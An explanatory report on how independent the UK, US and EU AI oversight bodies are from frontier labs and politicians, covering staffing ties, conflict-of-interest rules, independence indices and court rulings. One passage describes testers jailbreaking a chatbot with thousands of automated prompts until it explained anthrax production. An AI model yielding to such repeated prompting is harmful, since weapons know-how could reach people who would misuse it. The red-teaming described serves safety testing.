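# Keeping AI oversight bodies independent: institutional design, conflicts of interest and the movement of officials to and from AI companies

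## The new AI oversight bodies and where their staff come from

An AI oversight body is a public body that tests, monitors or regulates AI systems, whether or not it can give orders to companies. The first ones date from 2023 and 2024. The United Kingdom has the AI Security Institute (AISI), the United States has CAISI, a testing centre in the Commerce Department, and the European Union has the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission. Much of their work concerns the few companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies, known as frontier labs, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

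A government that wants to examine a frontier AI model needs people who understand how companies build it and how it can fail. Most of these people work or have worked for a frontier lab. An oversight body therefore recruits from the industry it examines, and some of its staff may later return there. This raises the problem of independence, which is how such a body can reach and publish findings when a company or a minister would rather it did not.

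### The UK AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced AISI in November 2023 at an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces it to a Foundation Model Taskforce that the government announced in April 2023, renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and then turned into the AI Safety Institute. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025.

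The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its website says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff, as well as people in policy and operations. It also has priority access to publicly funded computing power worth over £1.5 billion. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published in October, promised an additional £120 million without saying over how many years. The institute's place in government may also have changed. The Cabinet Office issued *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) the same month, jointly with AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, but not with the science department.

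Much of the work is attacking models to see what they will do. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) described four experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When the model refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. The team reports such weaknesses to the company, which tries to fix them and reports back. In April 2026 AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to Mythos, a model Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. AISI released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

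AISI can't order a company to do anything. It has no regulatory power, and it depends on the labs for access to unreleased models.

### The US centre, CAISSI

The American body also dates from November 2023, when the Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It now appears on its official NIST page as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The latest name followed an executive order of September 2026. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order told all federal departments to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence".

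CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. Press reports sometimes describe the centre as an independent division of the department, which overstates its separateness. The centre also had no law of its own in mid-2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee had voted unanimously for a bill to put the centre into statute and rename it again, but a committee vote is an early step in Congress.

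Congress gave the centre a small budget of up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. The *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for more, reports that this money came out of the $55 million for NIST's AI work, which was itself part of NIST's total of $1.85 billion. The committee's bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure.

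Staff numbers are harder to pin down. Araujo and colleagues counted around a dozen people in 2024. In November 2026 ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) still called the centre tiny, put its budget at about one-eighth of AISI's, and reported departures and the lack of a permanent leader. It also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. However, NIST is taking public comments until February 2027 on the centre's draft guidance for measuring "uplift", roughly the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system. This guidance covers how to test, but doesn't provide the missing test results that Congress had begun asking about in August.

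CAISI's official tasks are in tension. It must evaluate AI systems for national security risks, especially cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It must also serve as industry's main point of contact in the federal government and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Speaking up for companies while evaluating their systems makes it harder for CAISI to stay neutral, whatever the merits of either task.

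### The EU AI Office

According to Araujo and colleagues, the European Commission launched the EU AI Office in early 2024 with €46.5 million in setup funding. When the Commission set out the Office's structure that May, it planned for more than 140 staff, including technical specialists, lawyers and economists. The Office's AI safety unit does work much like AISI's, including evaluating general-purpose models.

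The Office differs in its legal basis. The EU AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the European market, and the Office supervises how they carry out those duties. National authorities handle most other AI systems. The Office is part of the Commission, the EU's executive, so its formal decisions are the Commission's.

### Testing by consent and testing by law

AISI and CAISI test unreleased models under voluntary agreements with labs. The terms determine what the testers see and when. In 2026, CAISI reached such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026), they cover testing before and after release as well as joint research, and build on older partnerships that the centre had renegotiated to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives.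 NIST announced the new agreements in May and later took the announcement down, CIO Dive reported.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order issued in June, extended the voluntary approach. It told several agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in that part authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, while the Commerce Department, through NIST's director, has only a right to be consulted. The order doesn't mention CAISSI by name, but Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described the centre as having a role in the administration's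 testing of models before deployment.

Companies have reason to consent, because they get free testing by specialists, some of whom know things about weapons and hacking that a private firm does not. But companies set the limits on what they share, and accounts of those limits differ. The New York Times reported that AISI's researchers receive no information about how companies train and create the top models, while AISI's website mentions "privileged access" to the labs' development approaches. Both may be true if the labs discuss their safety methods but not the details of training.

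An oversight body doesn't need a developer's consent to test a model once the developer has published its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone can then download it. CAISSI, for example, needed no permission to assess GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Consent still matters for closed models, and for any model before its release.

The EU AI Office works on a different basis, because the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose models and require access to the models to evaluate them. A provider that refuses or supplies misleading information can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Act set August 2026 for these fines to start, so there is little enforcement to judge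 them by.

An official with the legal power to demand any document still needs the expertise to know which document to ask for and whether the answer is complete. The Office therefore needs much the same kind of staff as AISI and CAISI.

### Why the expertise sits in a few companies

Training a frontier model takes more computing power than almost any university or ministry can afford. Obernolte told his committee that as these needs grow, advanced AI research "might only be done behind closed doors by large companies". Much of the relevant skill comes from practice, such as watching training runs go wrong or seeing a model find an unintended way to score well on a test. People outside the labs get less of that practice and often see a model only once it is finished. The labs also publish selectively and pay very well.

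A new oversight body has roughly three ways to get the knowledge it needs. One is to hire people who already have it, as the AI Security Institute (AISI) did from the start. Its *Third progress report* recorded 23 new researchers and leaders from DeepMind and Oxford within its first months. Its present leadership includes former members of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, among them Jade Leung, whom the government made vice-chair in September 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Others came from universities, nonprofit labs and the intelligence services, so former AI company staff are an important part of AISI but not all of it.

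An oversight body can also borrow expertise. AISI has more than £15 million to distribute in grants to outside researchers, and it has run joint tests with its American counterpart. CAISSI has a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit. Another option is secondment, in which an employer lends out a member of staff temporarily. Borrowing is quick, but a borrowed expert usually still has another employer, which may have a stake in the result.

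The body can also train its own people. They start with the fewest ties to industry, but this route takes the longest. Obernolte's committee also backed a bill to make permanent the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers and students, which would increase the number of people who have worked on large models outside a company. The executive order of June 2026 expanded a federal hiring scheme for cybersecurity specialists. However, a frontier lab would like to hire someone who has spent three years testing frontier models for a government. According to The New York Times, some AISI staff who turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages call their work a government "tour of duty", which suggests that they see it as temporary.

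### Pressure from companies and pressure from politicians

Araujo and colleagues described the first institutes' relationship with industry as productively close, and noted critics' concern that this closeness might affect the institutes' impartiality. Even without threats or favours, a body that needs a company's consent to test its models can be under pressure, because it could lose access to the next model if it writes a harsh report. Its staff may have friends at the company, own shares in it or hope to work there. They may simply have learned to see risk as the company does.

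Politicians can put pressure on these bodies in other ways. Ministers control budgets, choose and dismiss leaders, and can often decide what a body publishes. All of these bodies are part of an executive branch that also wants AI investment. In the autumn of 2026, Reuters relayed a report of plans to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. Critics quoted by ABC News feared that the centre's findings could be altered or muted in deference to the tech industry, while others thought that closeness to the president might bring it prominence and money. The critics' fear involves both company and political pressure, because a company that cannot sway the testers may still be able to sway their political superiors.

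### Where ethics rules apply

Governments have long had rules for officials with ties to the people they oversee. These rules apply when an official joins from another employer, perhaps owning shares; while the official serves and may handle cases that involve those ties; and when the official leaves for another job.

Suppose the inspector owns shares in a pizza chain with a branch in the town. She has a *conflict of interest*, a private interest that could improperly influence an official's work. The conflict is actual if the branch is on her list this week, potential if it might be on it next year, and apparent if she has sold the shares but the neighbours reasonably believe she still owns them. One remedy is *recusal*, which means an official withdraws from a matter in which they have a private interest. A colleague would then inspect the branch. Another is *divestiture*, which means selling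 or giving up a financial interest to remove a conflict. The inspector would sell her shares, as AISI's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined.

Suppose the inspector used to manage one of the chain's kitchens and later returns to the company as its head of hygiene. The movement of people in either direction between a public body and the industry it oversees is called the *revolving door*. The town might impose a *cooling-off period*, a fixed time during which a restriction on former officials applies. For example, she might be barred from dealing with her old office on the chain's behalf for a year after leaving.

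*Regulatory capture* occurs when a regulator serves the interests of those it regulates instead of the public. A town's restaurant inspectors would be captured if they routinely warned restaurants the day before a surprise visit. This could happen even if none of them had ever worked in a restaurant, and an inspectorate full of former cooks might be the strictest in the country because cooks know where to look for dirt.

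## What independence means and how it differs from trust

Calling a body independent means little without saying whom it is independent of, in which decisions, and what protects that independence. For example, a restaurant inspector who owns no shares in any restaurant is independent of the restaurants, but she is not independent of the mayor if she could lose her job for closing the mayor's favourite café.

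An AI oversight body needs independence from at least two outside groups, the frontier labs and the politicians above it. Either could try to influence its decisions, from which models to test to how to word and publish the conclusions. A body could control every test it runs and still need a minister's approval to publish anything. A statute may protect its independence, for example by limiting a minister's power to dismiss its head. The protection may also be only custom, where ministers could interfere but fear the embarrassment.

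A body can be independent of some of those who might pressure it but not others. The EU treaties forbid the European Commission to take instructions from national governments, and this protects the EU AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The Office has no comparable protection from the commissioners, who formally make its decisions.

### Formal and actual independence

*Formal independence* is the protection from outside influence that a body's legal rules give it. *Actual independence* is the degree to which the body decides without outside influence in practice. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, study independence from politicians. They treat it as reduced when politicians interfere through threats or inducements, and also when the regulator takes into account what politicians would prefer. The second is much harder to observe because nobody gives an order.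 For example, testers might soften a report because they know what the minister hopes to read.

A regulator can be more or less independent in practice than its statute suggests. In Commonwealth countries, drafters typically give ministers broad powers without expecting them to be used regularly, so a regulator may have more freedom than the law implies. In other countries, politicians are used to ignoring legal provisions that get in their way. Busuioc interviewed senior practitioners for *Accountability, Control and Independence* and found that some European Union agencies had far less autonomy in practice than their legal rules provided, because of continuing outside controls.

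Independence is also easy to confuse with other virtues, such as competence. Britain's Financial Services Authority was independent on paper and in practice, with more than 2,500 staff and considerable powers. Yet Gilardi and Maggetti (2010) point out in *The independence of regulatory authorities* that it was publicly blamed for "light-touch" supervision and for failing to prevent the financial crisis of 2008, and the government then planned to break it up.

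Independence is also different from neutrality. An oversight body could be independent of every company and minister and still lean heavily one way if its staff all believed that advanced AI was harmless, or all believed that it would end in catastrophe.

An independent oversight body can still be held accountable. A parliamentary committee can require testers to explain last month's conclusions, and they can explain them fully without changing them. A minister who tells testers what to conclude is controlling them instead. In practice, accountability and control can be hard to separate, for instance when the committee also sets the testers' budget for next year.

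### Gilardi's index

Political scientists have tried to put a number on formal independence. The best-known attempt for regulators is an index that Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, applied to 106 regulators in 17 Western European countries. They covered seven sectors, from telecommunications to food safety. He sent the regulators' officials questionnaires about the procedures in their statutes, gave each answer a score between 0 and 1, and grouped the questions under five headings:

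- the agency's head
- its management board
- its relations with government and parliament
- its finances and organisation
- its regulatory powers

Each heading contributes a fifth of the total, so the index also runs from 0 (no independence) to 1 (full independence).

Suppose a new law gave the head of an AI oversight body a five-year term (0.60), renewable once (0.50). A single minister appoints the head (0) but can dismiss them only for reasons unrelated to policy (0.67). The head may hold no other government office (1.00), and the law makes independence a requirement for the job (1.00). If the six answers count equally, their average score is 0.63. If the minister could instead dismiss the head at will, that average would fall to 0.52, but the body's score on the whole index would fall by only about 0.02, which many people would think understates the change.

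The average score was 0.41 and the highest was 0.83. About a fifth of the regulators scored 0 because a ministry did the regulating itself, without a separate authority. This scoring rule matters for the AI bodies, which are all inside a larger part of the executive.

| Part of the index | AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head and board (two parts) | Government chooses the chair and vice-chair | No permanent head in November 2026 | A Commission official is in charge |
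| Government and parliament | Part of a government department | Part of NIST, in the Commerce Department; no law of its own in mid-2026 | Part of the Commission, which takes its formal decisions |
| Finance and organisation | Government money | A share of NIST's budget from Congress | Commission money |
| Powers | Cannot give companies orders | Tests by agreement; cannot give companies orders | Can demand documents and access to models, and seek fines, under the Commission's authority |

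Under Gilardi's rule all three would score 0, or close to it if particular answers earned credit. The EU AI Office has strong powers over companies but little protection from its own superiors. For reasons like this, Hanretty and Koop treat the scope of a regulator's powers as separate from its independence, whereas Gilardi counts powers towards the independence score.

Gilardi's findings make the low scores less surprising. He found that regulators of telecommunications and electricity were on average about twice as independent as those of medicines, food safety and the environment. His explanation is that a government can promise friendly rules to a company that lays cables or builds a power station, then change them after the company has invested. Handing the rules to an independent regulator makes the promise easier to believe. This reason for independence is weaker where the aim is to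 protect the public from harm, as it mostly is in AI testing.

Politicians may also grant independence to constrain their successors. Gilardi found more formal independence where governments with different preferences replaced each other fairly often, but less where turnover was very frequent, perhaps because a party that expects to return to office soon would also be constraining itself.

Gilardi built the index to measure independence from elected politicians, which limits its use for AI oversight. A regulator funded entirely by industry fees scores the full 1.00 for its source of money, while one funded by the government scores 0. AISI would therefore score as more independent if OpenAI and Google DeepMind paid for it. The index also gives a regulator points for having no duty to report to parliament, so it counts accountability as a loss of independence.

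Hanretty and Koop object that the weights are arbitrary and that the order of some answers has little justification. Their statistical model treats formal independence as a hidden quantity and estimates how closely each answer is related to it. The rule on whether the head may hold other public offices was the most closely related, with a value of 1.52, while the source of funding was hardly related, at 0.13. They dropped four questions, including those on reporting to parliament and on who appoints the head and the board.

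### Whether the law makes a body independent in practice

*De facto independence after delegation* (Maggetti, 2007) compared the formal independence of 16 Western European regulators, meaning their protection in law, with their independence in practice. It used fuzzy-set analysis, which scores how fully each case belongs to a category such as "independent in practice" and then looks for conditions that always accompany it. Formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. Independence in practice depended more on a regulator's age, its membership of European networks of regulators and the number of "veto players", the political actors whose agreement a change requires.

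Gilardi and Maggetti compared the 16 regulators' formal independence with their independence in practice. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, and Sweden's competition authority were more independent in practice than on paper, while Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecommunications regulator were less so. The fitted line had a slope of 0.37, with a standard error of 0.43, and formal independence accounted for only 5 per cent of the variation in practical independence. With so few cases, the data are consistent with a slope of zero and also with a slope of one, at which each gain on paper would bring an equal gain in practice. The study is therefore good evidence that some regulators' practical independence differs from their formal independence, but it gives little reason to conclude that the law makes no difference.

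Maggetti's measure of actual independence includes how often politicians and regulators meet, how much outsiders influence the budget, and how often people move through the revolving door. A body that hires heavily from industry therefore counts as less independent by definition. The measure can't show whether that hiring changes the body's decisions, which is what we would want to know about AISI.

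Hanretty and Koop used a cruder measure on more cases. They collected the terms of 321 chief executives at 87 Western European regulators and calculated two figures for each regulator. The first was turnover, which is one divided by the average number of years a chief executive stayed. The second was the share of changes of government that were followed by a new chief executive within six months. The Greek financial markets regulator, for example, replaced its chief executive after one of five changes of government, a share of 0.2. They put the two figures on a common scale and combined them, so that fewer departures counted as more independence.

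When the comparison held constant the number of veto players and the strength of the rule of law in each country, regulators with more formal independence did have more actual independence. Going from no formal independence to the maximum added between 1.05 and 1.12 points on the scale of actual independence, which ran from about −2 to 1.9. A more realistic increase of one standard deviation added around 0.2 points, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. Strengthening the rule of law by one standard deviation, roughly the gap between Spain and Britain, had a much larger effect.

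That result is positive but fragile. Without the adjustments, the correlation between formal and actual independence was only 0.03. Perhaps countries where politicians respect the law less also write stronger protections, which would hide the benefit in a simple comparison. Counting departures within nine or twelve months of a change of government, instead of six, also weakened the result, which then narrowly missed statistical significance even at a lenient threshold.

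Turnover is also a debatable proxy for independence, because a docile chief executive can stay for decades. Hanretty and Koop checked for this and found only 26 chief executives who had served 12 years or more. Of these, 18 led regulators where no change of government had been followed by a quick replacement, and the lives of the other eight didn't suggest subservience. In an AI oversight body, turnover could easily mislead in the opposite direction. If its head left after a year for a higher salary at a frontier lab, the body would look politically weak even if no minister had ever interfered.

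Both studies suggest that a statute makes a regulator somewhat more independent, especially where politicians generally obey the law. Hanretty and Koop calculated that for the Greek financial regulator to become as independent as Germany's BaFin, Greece would have to become as law-abiding as Norway and also give the regulator the third-highest formal independence in the sample. Still, legislators can rewrite a statute in a year or two, whereas strengthening the rule of law takes longer.

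Independence also depends on how a body's staff act day to day. The OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016) argues that formal arrangements have to shape the everyday work of leaders and professional staff, and that a regulator's ability to act independently depends largely on how it attracts, keeps and motivates its people. This is a difficulty for AI oversight bodies, which compete with frontier labs for the same specialists.

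### Being trustworthy and being trusted

A body is trustworthy if it is competent and reports what it finds even when doing so is against its interests. It is trusted if people believe its reports. Bodies often have one of these qualities without the other. Everyone may trust a captured food inspectorate that gives out undeserved top marks until there is an outbreak of food poisoning, while a scandal elsewhere in government may destroy public confidence in an honest one.

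Trust in US federal agencies can move a long way for partisan reasons. AP-NORC (2026) found that the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26 per cent in 2024 to 49 per cent in 2026, while the share of Democrats fell from 72 to 41 per cent. The presidency changed hands in between. The agencies may well have changed too, but a change in their reliability could hardly explain why trust rose so much in one party and fell so much in the other. Partisanship probably also affects trust in an AI oversight body in the Commerce Department, however good its tests are.

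On AI itself, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an October poll by a progressive polling project. It asked people to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI. The results were:

| Choice | Share picking it |
|---|---|
| Independent experts outside government and the AI industry | 48% |
| A new federal AI agency, similar to the Food and Drug Administration | 33% |
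| AI companies | 21% |
| An international organisation, such as one run by the United Nations | 21% |
| None of those listed | 17% |

AISI, CAISI and the EU AI Office would all struggle to qualify as "independent experts", the most popular answer, because they are part of government and recruit from the industry. But the wording also makes that answer appealing, since few people would object to "independent experts" before learning who they were and who paid them.

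MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74 per cent of voters in another survey from the same month, for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies, wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. That is more than twice the share who picked a new federal agency from Navigator's list. Wording probably explains part of the gap, since "bipartisan" is an attractive word and voters can want an agency to exist without trusting it more than the alternatives.

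Most other polls measure whether people want AI regulated, and their results are fairly consistent. Navigator found that 66 per cent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, up six points from December 2025. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June by having them choose between pairs of policies, and they preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative. Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026), based on 2,840 people whose registration the firm had checked against voter files, found more support for government regulation among voters than among non-voters. A person could support these policies and still distrust the agency that writes the standards.

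AI companies are unpopular in Britain too. Three in five Britons say they aren't fans of the AI giants, according to *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026). This gives an oversight body some reason to worry about looking close to them, but it doesn't show that people trust a test less when the tester used to work at one. Researchers could check this by describing the same test result to two randomly assigned groups and telling only one about the tester's industry past.

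Newspaper coverage offers less direct evidence. Gilardi and Maggetti describe Maggetti's analysis of how the major national papers covered the British and Swiss competition commissions in 2006 and 2007. The British commission, which was independent in practice, got favourable coverage of its credibility but negative coverage of its efficiency. For the Swiss commission, independence from politicians wasn't enough, and they suggest that a regulator must also appear independent of the industries it regulates. The study covers only two commissions and measures press coverage rather than public trust. Still, it gives a reason to think that officials' ties to industry could reduce trust in a body even when those ties change none of its decisions.

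### Two test cases

An AI oversight body could have strong legal protections: its head serves a single nine-year term, no minister can overturn its findings, and it sets its own budget. It might score above 0.8 on Gilardi's index, near the top of his sample, and still see only the models and documents that companies choose to show it.

This body reaches its own conclusions but depends on the companies for its evidence. If a lab sends it a version with stronger safeguards than the one on sale, the testers will approve the wrong model even though nobody has interfered with their judgement. Gilardi's questions would reveal little of this, because he asks who holds the regulatory powers and not what information comes with them. The public might also trust such a body more than it deserves, since its legal protections are easier to see than the gaps in its evidence. Giving its head more protection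 would not address these problems, but a legal right to inspect the models would help, as would regularly publishing what each company refused to show.

A small team inside a ministry could have no statute, a head whom the minister can dismiss at will, and a score of 0 for formal independence. It could still find that a new model gives useful help with making a biological weapon, and publish that result a week before the launch, while the minister is trying to persuade the company to build a new data centre.

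The team showed actual independence in that decision, whatever score an index would give it. How much the episode proves depends on whether the minister knew in time to stop it and how badly he wanted to. The team could easily have been silenced without anyone breaking a law. CAISSI's halt in publication in 2026, whatever the cause, shows how easily a body's output can stop. A team in this position might also write its next report with the minister's displeasure in mind, which by Hanretty and Koop's definition would reduce its independence even if nobody gave it an order.

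An oversight body's best protection may be its reputation. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, cited by Hanretty and Koop, traced the independence of some American agencies in the early twentieth century to their reputations and broad networks of supporters. A minister who silences a team that doctors, soldiers and foreign governments rely on will face consequences. Such a reputation presumably takes time to build, but the evidence that older regulators are more independent is mixed. Maggetti found that they tended to be more independent in practice, while Hanretty and Koop found no clear effect of age. The AI bodies are still so young that few ministers have had a strong reason to silence one, so this protection is largely untested.

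## Independence from politicians: appointment, dismissal and reporting lines

A minister who dislikes a test result can replace the person who signed it, cut the testers' budget, give the work to another office or shelve the report. Legislators have devised protections against all of these, but the protections also make an oversight body harder to fix when it goes wrong.

### What each protection prevents and costs

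A fixed term sets when the head of an oversight body leaves, regardless of who is in office by then. If the term is longer than the electoral cycle, the head will at some point serve under ministers who had no part in choosing them. A renewable term protects independence less, because a head who wants to stay on depends on whoever decides on reappointment. The drawback of a fixed term is that a poor appointee also serves it in full. This matters more in AI than in a field like water regulation, because a head who understood the models of 2021 could be badly out of date by 2026.

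A fixed term gives an office-holder little protection if the minister can end it early. *Removal protection* is a legal rule that allows an office-holder to be dismissed only for stated causes, which in American statutes are usually "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". It stops a minister from dismissing someone over a disagreement. It also makes mediocre officials harder to dismiss, because the minister has to show a cause and may have to defend it in court. A government can still get around the rule by leaving the post vacant.

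A politician who wants a particular decision from a board of several members has to win over a majority. If the members' terms are staggered, one government can't easily replace them all. The governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, have staggered 14-year terms. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, credits these terms and removal protection with keeping individual presidents from remaking the Fed's leadership. But boards are slower than a single head, and it is harder to know whom to blame for their decisions. AISI published on Mythos within six days of its announcement, and a board that had to agree on the wording might well have taken longer.

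The Federal Reserve also earns interest on the government securities it holds, so Congress can't cut off its funding. An AI testing body has no such income. Legislators could set its budget for several years at a time, or let it charge the companies it tests, though fees would make it dependent on industry instead of politicians. Under either arrangement, legislators would give up their easiest means of restraining a body that had strayed from its purpose.

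A mandate in statute prevents a minister from abolishing a body or changing its purpose by memo. The American centre has had three names in about three years, and Congress did not vote on any of them. But a list of duties that Congress writes in 2026 may look outdated by 2028, and amending it could take another two years.

A right to publish costs little and may be the most useful protection for a body that can't give orders, because its findings are its main source of influence. A law could require publication within 30 days unless the minister explains in writing why not. Some details may need to be withheld, since a full account of how a model helped with a pathogen could help someone else produce it. Companies that voluntarily share unreleased models might also share less if the findings will be published. A rule on redactions could keep dangerous details out of reports, but it probably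 wouldn't stop companies from sharing less.

### The argument for insulation, and the democratic objection

The argument for keeping ministers at a distance starts from the premise that they sometimes want findings changed or delayed. This is plausible for AI, because governments also want the companies' investment. A government that allows the release of a risky model gets the investment now, and its successor may have to deal with any accident. Similarly, Caputo argues that a president who controlled the central bank might overheat the economy before every election, despite the later damage.

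Ministers also need some power over an oversight body to get their way with it. The power to dismiss its head or withhold a report is usually enough, and ministers may never have to use it if the staff know it exists.

The argument also assumes that political influence makes the findings worse. This is hard to dispute for measurements, because being elected gives nobody special insight into whether a model can help someone grow a pathogen. The assumption is much weaker for judgements about how much risk to accept. The *FRONTIER Act* (Obernolte, 2026), a bill for federal regulation of frontier AI, would define mitigation as acceptable if it is enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. People who agree about every test result could still disagree about whether the benefits outweigh the risk, and voters have as good a claim to settle that question as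 engineers do.

Finally, the argument for independence assumes that insulated officials do better than controlled ones, and this premise has the least evidence. Officials whom ministers can't control may come to favour the companies they meet every week. Britain's Financial Services Authority, for example, was independent but was still blamed for lax supervision.

Critics object that nobody elected the testers. Chief Justice John Roberts made a strong version of this objection in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a U.S. Supreme Court case about the Federal Trade Commission. He argued that when a president controls the whole executive, people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". He also argued that insulating an agency from the president doesn't remove politics from it, because its officials come to depend more on Congress. In support, he quoted a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now a justice, who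 dissented in the case.

The objection is much weaker if a body only tests and reports. A minister who reads that a model gives real help with a weapon can still permit its release, but then has to answer for that choice. If the minister can rewrite the finding first, voters never learn that there was a choice to make. Independent testers can therefore make politicians more accountable. This argument is weaker for a body that can ban a model, because an unelected official would then make the decision.

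### "Complete independence" in European law

The European Union has turned the argument for insulation into a legal test for data protection, but not for AI. A 1995 directive required national data protection authorities to act "with complete independence". In Germany, state governments scrutinised the authorities that supervised private companies. Germany argued that these authorities had to be independent only of the companies, and that the governments only checked whether decisions were lawful.

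The EU Court of Justice rejected this in *Commission v Germany* (C-518/07) in 2010. It held that complete independence meant freedom from any outside influence, direct or indirect, including the state's own. The risk of interference was enough, so the Commission didn't have to prove that a government had ever interfered. Authorities that know a government can overrule them may show "prior compliance" by making the decisions they expect it to accept. The judges added that a state government might favour companies that matter to the local economy, a concern similar to the one about ministers and frontier labs.

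Germany also raised the democratic objection. The Court replied that a parliament can still appoint an authority's leaders, define its powers by law and require it to report, while courts review its decisions. On this view, a body must be free from ministers' instructions but can remain subject to the legislature and the law.

The Court later applied the test to staffing in *Commission v Austria* (C-614/10, 2012). Austrian law protected the data protection commission's members from instructions, but the Court still found a breach because the member who ran the commission's daily business was a federal official supervised by a superior, its office was part of the Federal Chancellery, and the chancellor had an unconditional right to information about its work. The Court accepted that an authority's budget could sit within a ministry's, as long as this didn't compromise the authority's independence.

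Hungary replaced its data protection commissioner with a new authority, ending his six-year term more than two years early. In *Commission v Hungary* (C-288/12, 2014), the EU Court of Justice accepted that a country may reorganise its authorities but held that it must let the office-holder serve out the term. Otherwise, the threat of a reorganisation would encourage officials to comply with the government's wishes in advance. The General Data Protection Regulation now requires terms of at least four years and allows dismissal only for serious misconduct or no longer meeting the conditions for the job.

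None of the three AI bodies would pass this test. AISI, like the Austrian commission, is part of a government department, and it lacks even the legal freedom from instructions that the Austrian members had.

Article 70 of the EU AI Act is worded more mildly. It requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", but omits the word "complete" and sets no minimum term or grounds for dismissal. A country could plausibly comply by assigning the role to a unit inside a ministry, though the Court might one day interpret the article as requiring the same independence it requires of data protection authorities. For some sensitive uses of AI, such as policing and border control, the Act requires supervision by data protection authorities or by bodies that meet the same conditions.

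Article 70 covers only national authorities, so the EU AI Office, whose head answers through superiors to a commissioner, lacks even this protection. An inspector of AI in toys therefore has a legal guarantee of independence that the supervisors of frontier models lack. The Commission's protection from national governments doesn't help if the pressure comes from a commissioner who is also trying to attract AI investment to Europe.

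### Removal protection in the United States after *Slaughter*

American law has moved away from insulating agencies from the president. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), two years into a seven-year term without giving a cause. Humphrey died soon after, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. The Supreme Court ruled for the estate in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). It reasoned that the FTC exercised no part of the president's executive power, because its work was mainly "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative". Congress relied on the decision when it created later commissions, and Ballotpedia counts about 80 federal agencies with features of independence.

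The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* on 29 June 2026, by six votes to three. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, in March 2025, saying that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Roberts wrote that the FTC exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, enforces them against companies and sues in federal court, and that the president must therefore be able to dismiss its members at will. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that the Constitution contains no clause on removal and that the framers held more varied views than the majority allowed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

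A new AI regulator that wrote rules for frontier labs or fined them would almost certainly fall under this ruling. Congress could still put removal protection in the statute, but in earlier cases the Court struck out such clauses and left the rest of the law in force. If the Court did the same again, Congress would have created a powerful regulator that answers to the president. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in a concurring opinion that Congress might need a veto-proof majority to take such power back.

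Officials at a body that only tests and reports have a better chance of being protected from dismissal. The Court left open whether Congress can protect officials who exercise no executive power, and it pointed to an earlier case about work "of an investigative and informative nature" in aid of Congress. The president cannot dismiss the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office and serves a 15-year term. An AI testing office on that model could not give orders to labs, but neither can CAISSI now. The harder problem would be getting access to unreleased models, since companies might be less willing to share them with Congress's staff. CAISSI probably couldn't claim any such exception while it remains part of the Commerce Department and works for the executive.

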